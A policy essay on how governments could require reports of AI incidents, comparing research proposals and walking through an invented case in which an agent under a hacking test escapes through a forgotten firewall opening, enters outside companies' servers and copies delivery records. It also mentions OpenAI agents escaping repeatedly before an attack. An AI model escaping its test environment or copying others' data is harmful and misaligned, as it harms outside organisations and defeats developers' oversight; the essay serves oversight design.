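The best-known AI incidents of 2026 happened during tests. The offshore drilling rule suits them because it covers failures that crews find during testing. However, developers run many tests to make models fail, so a literal copy of the rule would produce too many reports of unremarkable failures. A better rule would require a report when a model reaches a system outside its test or disables a control that the developer relies on. An escape attempt that the test environment contains would count as a test result and would not need a report.

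California's governor asked for a change in this direction in a September order, which called for a definition that would include loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The research lags somewhat behind. Sidhu and colleagues' proposed monitoring guidelines cover only systems already in use, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

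Unlike a cracked valve, which stays cracked, a model can misbehave once and then behave perfectly in the next 20 runs. If an agent escapes in an average of one run in 50, an engineer who repeats the test 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing an escape, and would need about 150 runs to bring that chance below 5%. AI developers should be able to retract a report, as nuclear plants can, if the event did not happen or did not qualify for reporting, but not just because they couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

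Publishing on a fixed date, as SaferProducts.gov does, would also work for AI if the authority could withhold particular passages. Wei and Heim note that sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning, but that sharing information about security weaknesses carries risks. A single AI incident often involves both, so the form should put them in separate sections to leave officials less to separate before publication.

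### What researchers propose, and where they disagree

Wei and Heim describe a reporting scheme by seven choices. The table gives their options beside the choices in the worked example below.

| Dimension | Options | Choice in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning, with penalties for late or false reports |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties or governments | The developer tells a regulator and a custodian; victims can tell the regulator |
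| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
| How far the risk developed | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | Near misses and harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Developer named; victim's name confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Checking, sharing and publication |

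Researchers disagree most about which events companies should have to report. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, takes a broad view. Its 2025 paper on mandatory reporting, by Dixon and Frase, counts near misses as incidents and, according to Sidhu and colleagues, favours compulsory reports whatever the severity. The Future Society, a non-profit group, wants a national database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Its proposal would require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but reporting near misses would stay voluntary, according to *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database*.

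Wei and Heim cite a study in which 82% of the safety incidents reported in a hospital did no harm, so a scheme that ignored near misses would leave out most of the incidents people could learn from. But they also cite an estimate that near misses in health care happen up to 300 times as often as harm. At that rate, an authority that received ten reports of harm a year could receive 3,000 reports of near misses. A compulsory scheme therefore needs a narrow definition of the near misses that developers must report.

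Researchers also disagree about what the first report should contain. CSET's list of components includes the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. Sidhu and colleagues note that the list also includes detailed technical documents and whether anyone can remedy the harm. They propose a shorter first report covering the system's identity, how people were using it, the main types of harm, rough numbers and suspected causes. The European Commission's template likewise leaves the definitive cause to the final report.

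Ezell and colleagues divide the information differently, between what a developer should report and what it should keep for investigators. The report would give:

- the exact version of the model and system
- settings that affect its behaviour, such as the random seed (a number that fixes the software's random choices)
- the tools the agent had and what they let it do
- logs with sensitive material removed.

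The developer would keep the complete logs, a history of changes to the system and a record of what each tool did. For serious incidents, it would also let investigators work with the model, perhaps on the developer's premises.

A developer with a 72-hour deadline could probably supply the items on the shorter list from Sidhu and colleagues, plus the AI system's version and settings, which the developer's computers should record automatically. CSET's fuller list would suit a later report better. Gailmard and colleagues argue that a scheme must fit the incentives of those involved, scale efficiently and connect with existing government systems. A long first form would make it harder to scale efficiently.

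Proposals also differ on what the recipient should do with a report. CSET wants an independent agency to investigate facts that may not be apparent at first. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a voluntary, confidential hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which doesn't regulate AI companies. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would give government a stronger role. Developers would have to make a national security case before releasing a frontier model, and after an incident a government agency would help change their safety and security procedures.

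Evidence from data breaches supports making reports compulsory. Wei and Heim cite research finding that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% after states required companies to report breaches to their attorneys general. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. The duty to report may have made companies more careful, but a misbehaving model is harder to recognise than a stolen customer database.

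The Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53, which Ziosi co-wrote, focuses on how to carry out an existing law. It identifies triage, or deciding which incident information needs attention first, as an early choice that could shape California's approach for years. One of the report's writers now works at Cal OES, the office that receives the reports. The Carnegie report relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to check their claims. CSET puts more weight on a standard set of facts and a separate investigator.

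Sidhu and colleagues list triage among the unsolved problems, along with whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many. OpenAI's agents escaped repeatedly before the Hugging Face attack, so an authority might have received one report or dozens, depending on the counting rule. An incident's "end date" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

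### Rules for an invented incident

The following hypothetical scheme combines rules from several industries and applies them to an AI agent that enters an outside company's systems during a test.

| Stage | Rule in the illustration | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches a system outside its test or disables a control, even if nobody is hurt | The FRONTIER Act, which drops the injury requirement for loss of control |
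| Start of the deadline | The first alert or complaint, even if nobody has verified it | US automated-car crash reports |
| Initial report | 72 hours | New York's AI law |
| Records | The developer preserves all relevant logs from the first alert | The proposed US rule on cyber incidents |
| Routing | One form goes to the regulator and a neutral custodian | Offshore drilling |
| Missing items | The developer supplies each one or explains why it can't | US automated-car crash reports |
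| Regular updates | An update, or confirmation that nothing has changed, every four weeks | The EU Code's timetable and US pipelines' duty to confirm |
| Public record | Publication six weeks after the initial report, with the developer's comments | SaferProducts.gov |
| Old versions | They stay on file beside the correction | US nuclear event notices |

Two further rules are specific to the illustration. A developer must warn an affected organisation within 24 hours of identifying it, and must report an important new fact within five days.

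Counting the deadline from an alert avoids an argument about when the developer "discovered" the incident. California's law doesn't define that word. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, advises them to define it themselves, so two companies could reasonably start counting on different days.

### The first ten days

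On Monday 1 March 2027, a developer is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. At 2:10 am, one of its agents reaches the internet and enters a logistics company's server through a flaw in a file-transfer program, and nobody notices.

**Tuesday 2 March.** At 9 am, a monitoring tool flags the unusual traffic. The 72 hours begin, although the staff don't yet know whether the alert is real. They stop the test two hours later and preserve its logs.

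**Wednesday 3 March.** At 3 pm, engineers find the logistics company's address in the logs. The developer telephones the company the same evening, ahead of the 3 pm Thursday deadline for warning it.

At 8 am on Friday 5 March, an hour before the deadline, the developer files its initial report. The regulator gives the report a number, which every later version will carry.

| Field | Developer's entry | Certainty |
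|---|---|---|
| Access began | 1 March, 2:10 am | Known |
| Access ended | 1 March, about 5:40 am | Estimated |
| First alert | 2 March, 9 am | Known |
| Model | Unreleased research model, with its version number, random seed and other settings | Known |
| Circumstances | Hacking test with some safeguards off; 400 runs in the same environment since January | Known |
| Tools | Web browser and a program for running code; versions left blank | Missing |
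| How the agent got in | A flaw in a named file-transfer program | Known |
| Organisations affected | One logistics company | Estimated |
| Harm | Agent copied about 1,200 delivery records; no injuries | Estimated |
| Worst known event, and where the logs show it | Records included home addresses; 150 lines of the log identified | Known |
| Suspected cause | A badly configured firewall | Estimated |
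| Earlier similar events | Left blank | Missing |

The certainty column makes it safer for the developer to guess. The field for the worst known event helps prevent a repeat of the Cruise case. The number of runs gives the regulator some idea of how often the agent had a chance to escape.

An official reads the report that morning and triages it by first asking whether the agent, or any copy of it, is still running. The developer confirms that it stopped the test on Tuesday, so the case can wait until after the weekend.

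**Monday 8 March.** The regulator sends a notice of the two missing items and asks for a reply by Thursday.

On Tuesday 9 March, the logistics company files its own report, which puts the number of copied records at 1,900. The regulator asks the developer to explain the difference.

**Thursday 11 March.** The developer sends version 2. The developer had counted the files the agent opened but not those the agent copied in bulk, and now accepts the figure of 1,900. It supplies the tool versions and says it is still searching the earlier runs for similar events, which it expects to finish on 26 March.

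### Should the custodian or the regulator get the report?

In this example both receive it. A legislature could reasonably choose only one, which would change what happened next.

Suppose the developer had filed only with a neutral custodian, such as NIST. The developer's staff might have written more freely about the firewall. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes avoid seeking out reports of incidents they think will reflect badly on them. A custodian has less reason to do so. But the regulator would still have received the logistics company's account, with no developer's report to compare it with, and the figure of 1,200 might never have changed. The custodian also could not have made the developer answer questions.

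Filing only with the regulator would be cheaper and would keep responsibility in one place. But reports might be less candid, because the developer's lawyers could replace the suspected cause with a promise to investigate. The evidence from aviation isn't enough to determine how much less candid they would be.

The industry's own channel would be a weak substitute for a public custodian. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how Frontier Model Forum members use their information-sharing agreement are unclear. A private evaluator would have a different problem because evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors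 are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories, Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports.

### Finding the cause

An evaluator could still help check the report. California's expert panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators itself, and the regulator in this example assigns the evaluator.

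**Monday 15 March.** The evaluator starts work at the developer's offices. It recreates the test from the saved version and settings, using a simulated internet. The agent leaves the test environment in five of 50 runs. With only five runs, the evaluator would have had about a 59% chance of seeing no escape, and might have doubted the developer's account.

On **Friday 26 March**, the developer finishes searching its logs and finds that agents had reached the internet in two earlier runs, on 24 and 26 February. It finds no sign that the agents entered anyone else's systems. These are important new facts, so the developer must report them by 31 March.

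**Monday 29 March.** Engineers find the cause. The firewall had worked until 22 February, when another team opened it for a different test and forgot to close it. An automatic warning went to the mailbox of an employee who had left the company.

On Wednesday 31 March, the developer sends version 3 of its report, which includes the cause and the two earlier escapes. Only 25 of the 400 runs took place after the firewall was opened, and agents escaped in three of those 25. A regulator that had divided three by 400 would have greatly underestimated the escape rate.

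The new explanation also changes the lesson for other companies. Version 1 would lead them to check their firewall settings, while version 3 would lead them to ask who can change those settings and who receives the warnings. The custodian compares the report with others in its files and finds two more cases of forgotten firewall openings. It sends all developers a short notice that names none of the companies.

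The first four-week update is due on **Friday 2 April**. The developer has nothing to add, so it confirms version 3. The regulator sends the developer a draft of the public record, leaving ten working days for comments.

### The public record

On **Friday 16 April**, six weeks after the initial report, the regulator publishes the record. It would have done so even if the developer had still been disputing the wording.

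| Subject | Regulator's copy | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Name | Name |
| Organisation affected | Name and contact details | "A logistics company" |
| Model | Internal version number and settings | "An unreleased research model" |
| Way in | Name of the file-transfer program and the steps the agent took | "A software flaw; details due on 28 May" |
| Harm | List of the 1,900 records | The agent copied 1,900 delivery records, including home addresses |
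| Cause | Staff names and messages | Another team left a firewall open, and the warning went to an unread mailbox |
| Earlier events | Logs of both runs | Agents reached the internet twice before but entered no outside systems |

The maker of the file-transfer program expects to release a fix on 30 April. The regulator will therefore withhold the technical details until 28 May, which gives users four weeks to install the fix. If the fix is late, the maker can ask for a new date but has to give a reason.

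The regulator could have published much earlier. A record released on 8 March would have warned other possible victims within days. But it would have contained the wrong number of copied records and an incomplete cause, and some readers would never have seen the corrections. It could also have led attackers to an unfixed flaw.

Alternatively, it could have waited for the final report, which the EU Code allows up to 60 days after an incident is resolved. If the developer considered this incident resolved when the fix came out on 30 April, the report would be due on 29 June. The public would get a more reliable account, but almost four months after the break-in.

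A brief notice on 8 March would avoid some of the drawbacks of both choices. It could list the internet addresses the agent had operated from and ask companies to search their logs for them, without describing the flaw or suggesting a cause. It might still embarrass the developer before anyone had checked the report, but that harm would be small compared with the benefit of an earlier warning.

### A correction after publication

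On **Tuesday 20 April**, a printing company reads the public record and searches its own logs. It finds that someone copied files from one of its servers on 26 February and reports this directly to the regulator.

**Thursday 22 April.** The developer checks again and confirms that its agent was responsible. Its earlier search had looked for logins, but the printing company's server didn't require one. The statement that agents had entered no outside systems in the earlier runs was wrong.

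**Tuesday 27 April.** The developer sends version 4 on the last day allowed. The regulator corrects the public record the next day, leaving the old statement visible with the date and reason for the change, and opens a separate report for the February break-in. The developer pays no penalty for the error, because its staff did not know about the break-in when they filed version 3 and they corrected the report on time. The regulator also asks the developer to use the better search method on the other escape, on 24 February.

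With a notice on 8 March, the printing company could have found the stolen files six weeks earlier. If the regulator had waited until 29 June, the company would have found them ten weeks later, assuming it still had its logs. The developer's logs mattered just as much. If the developer had deleted them after 30 days, those from 26 February would have been gone by 28 March, and nobody could have confirmed which company's agent had copied the files.
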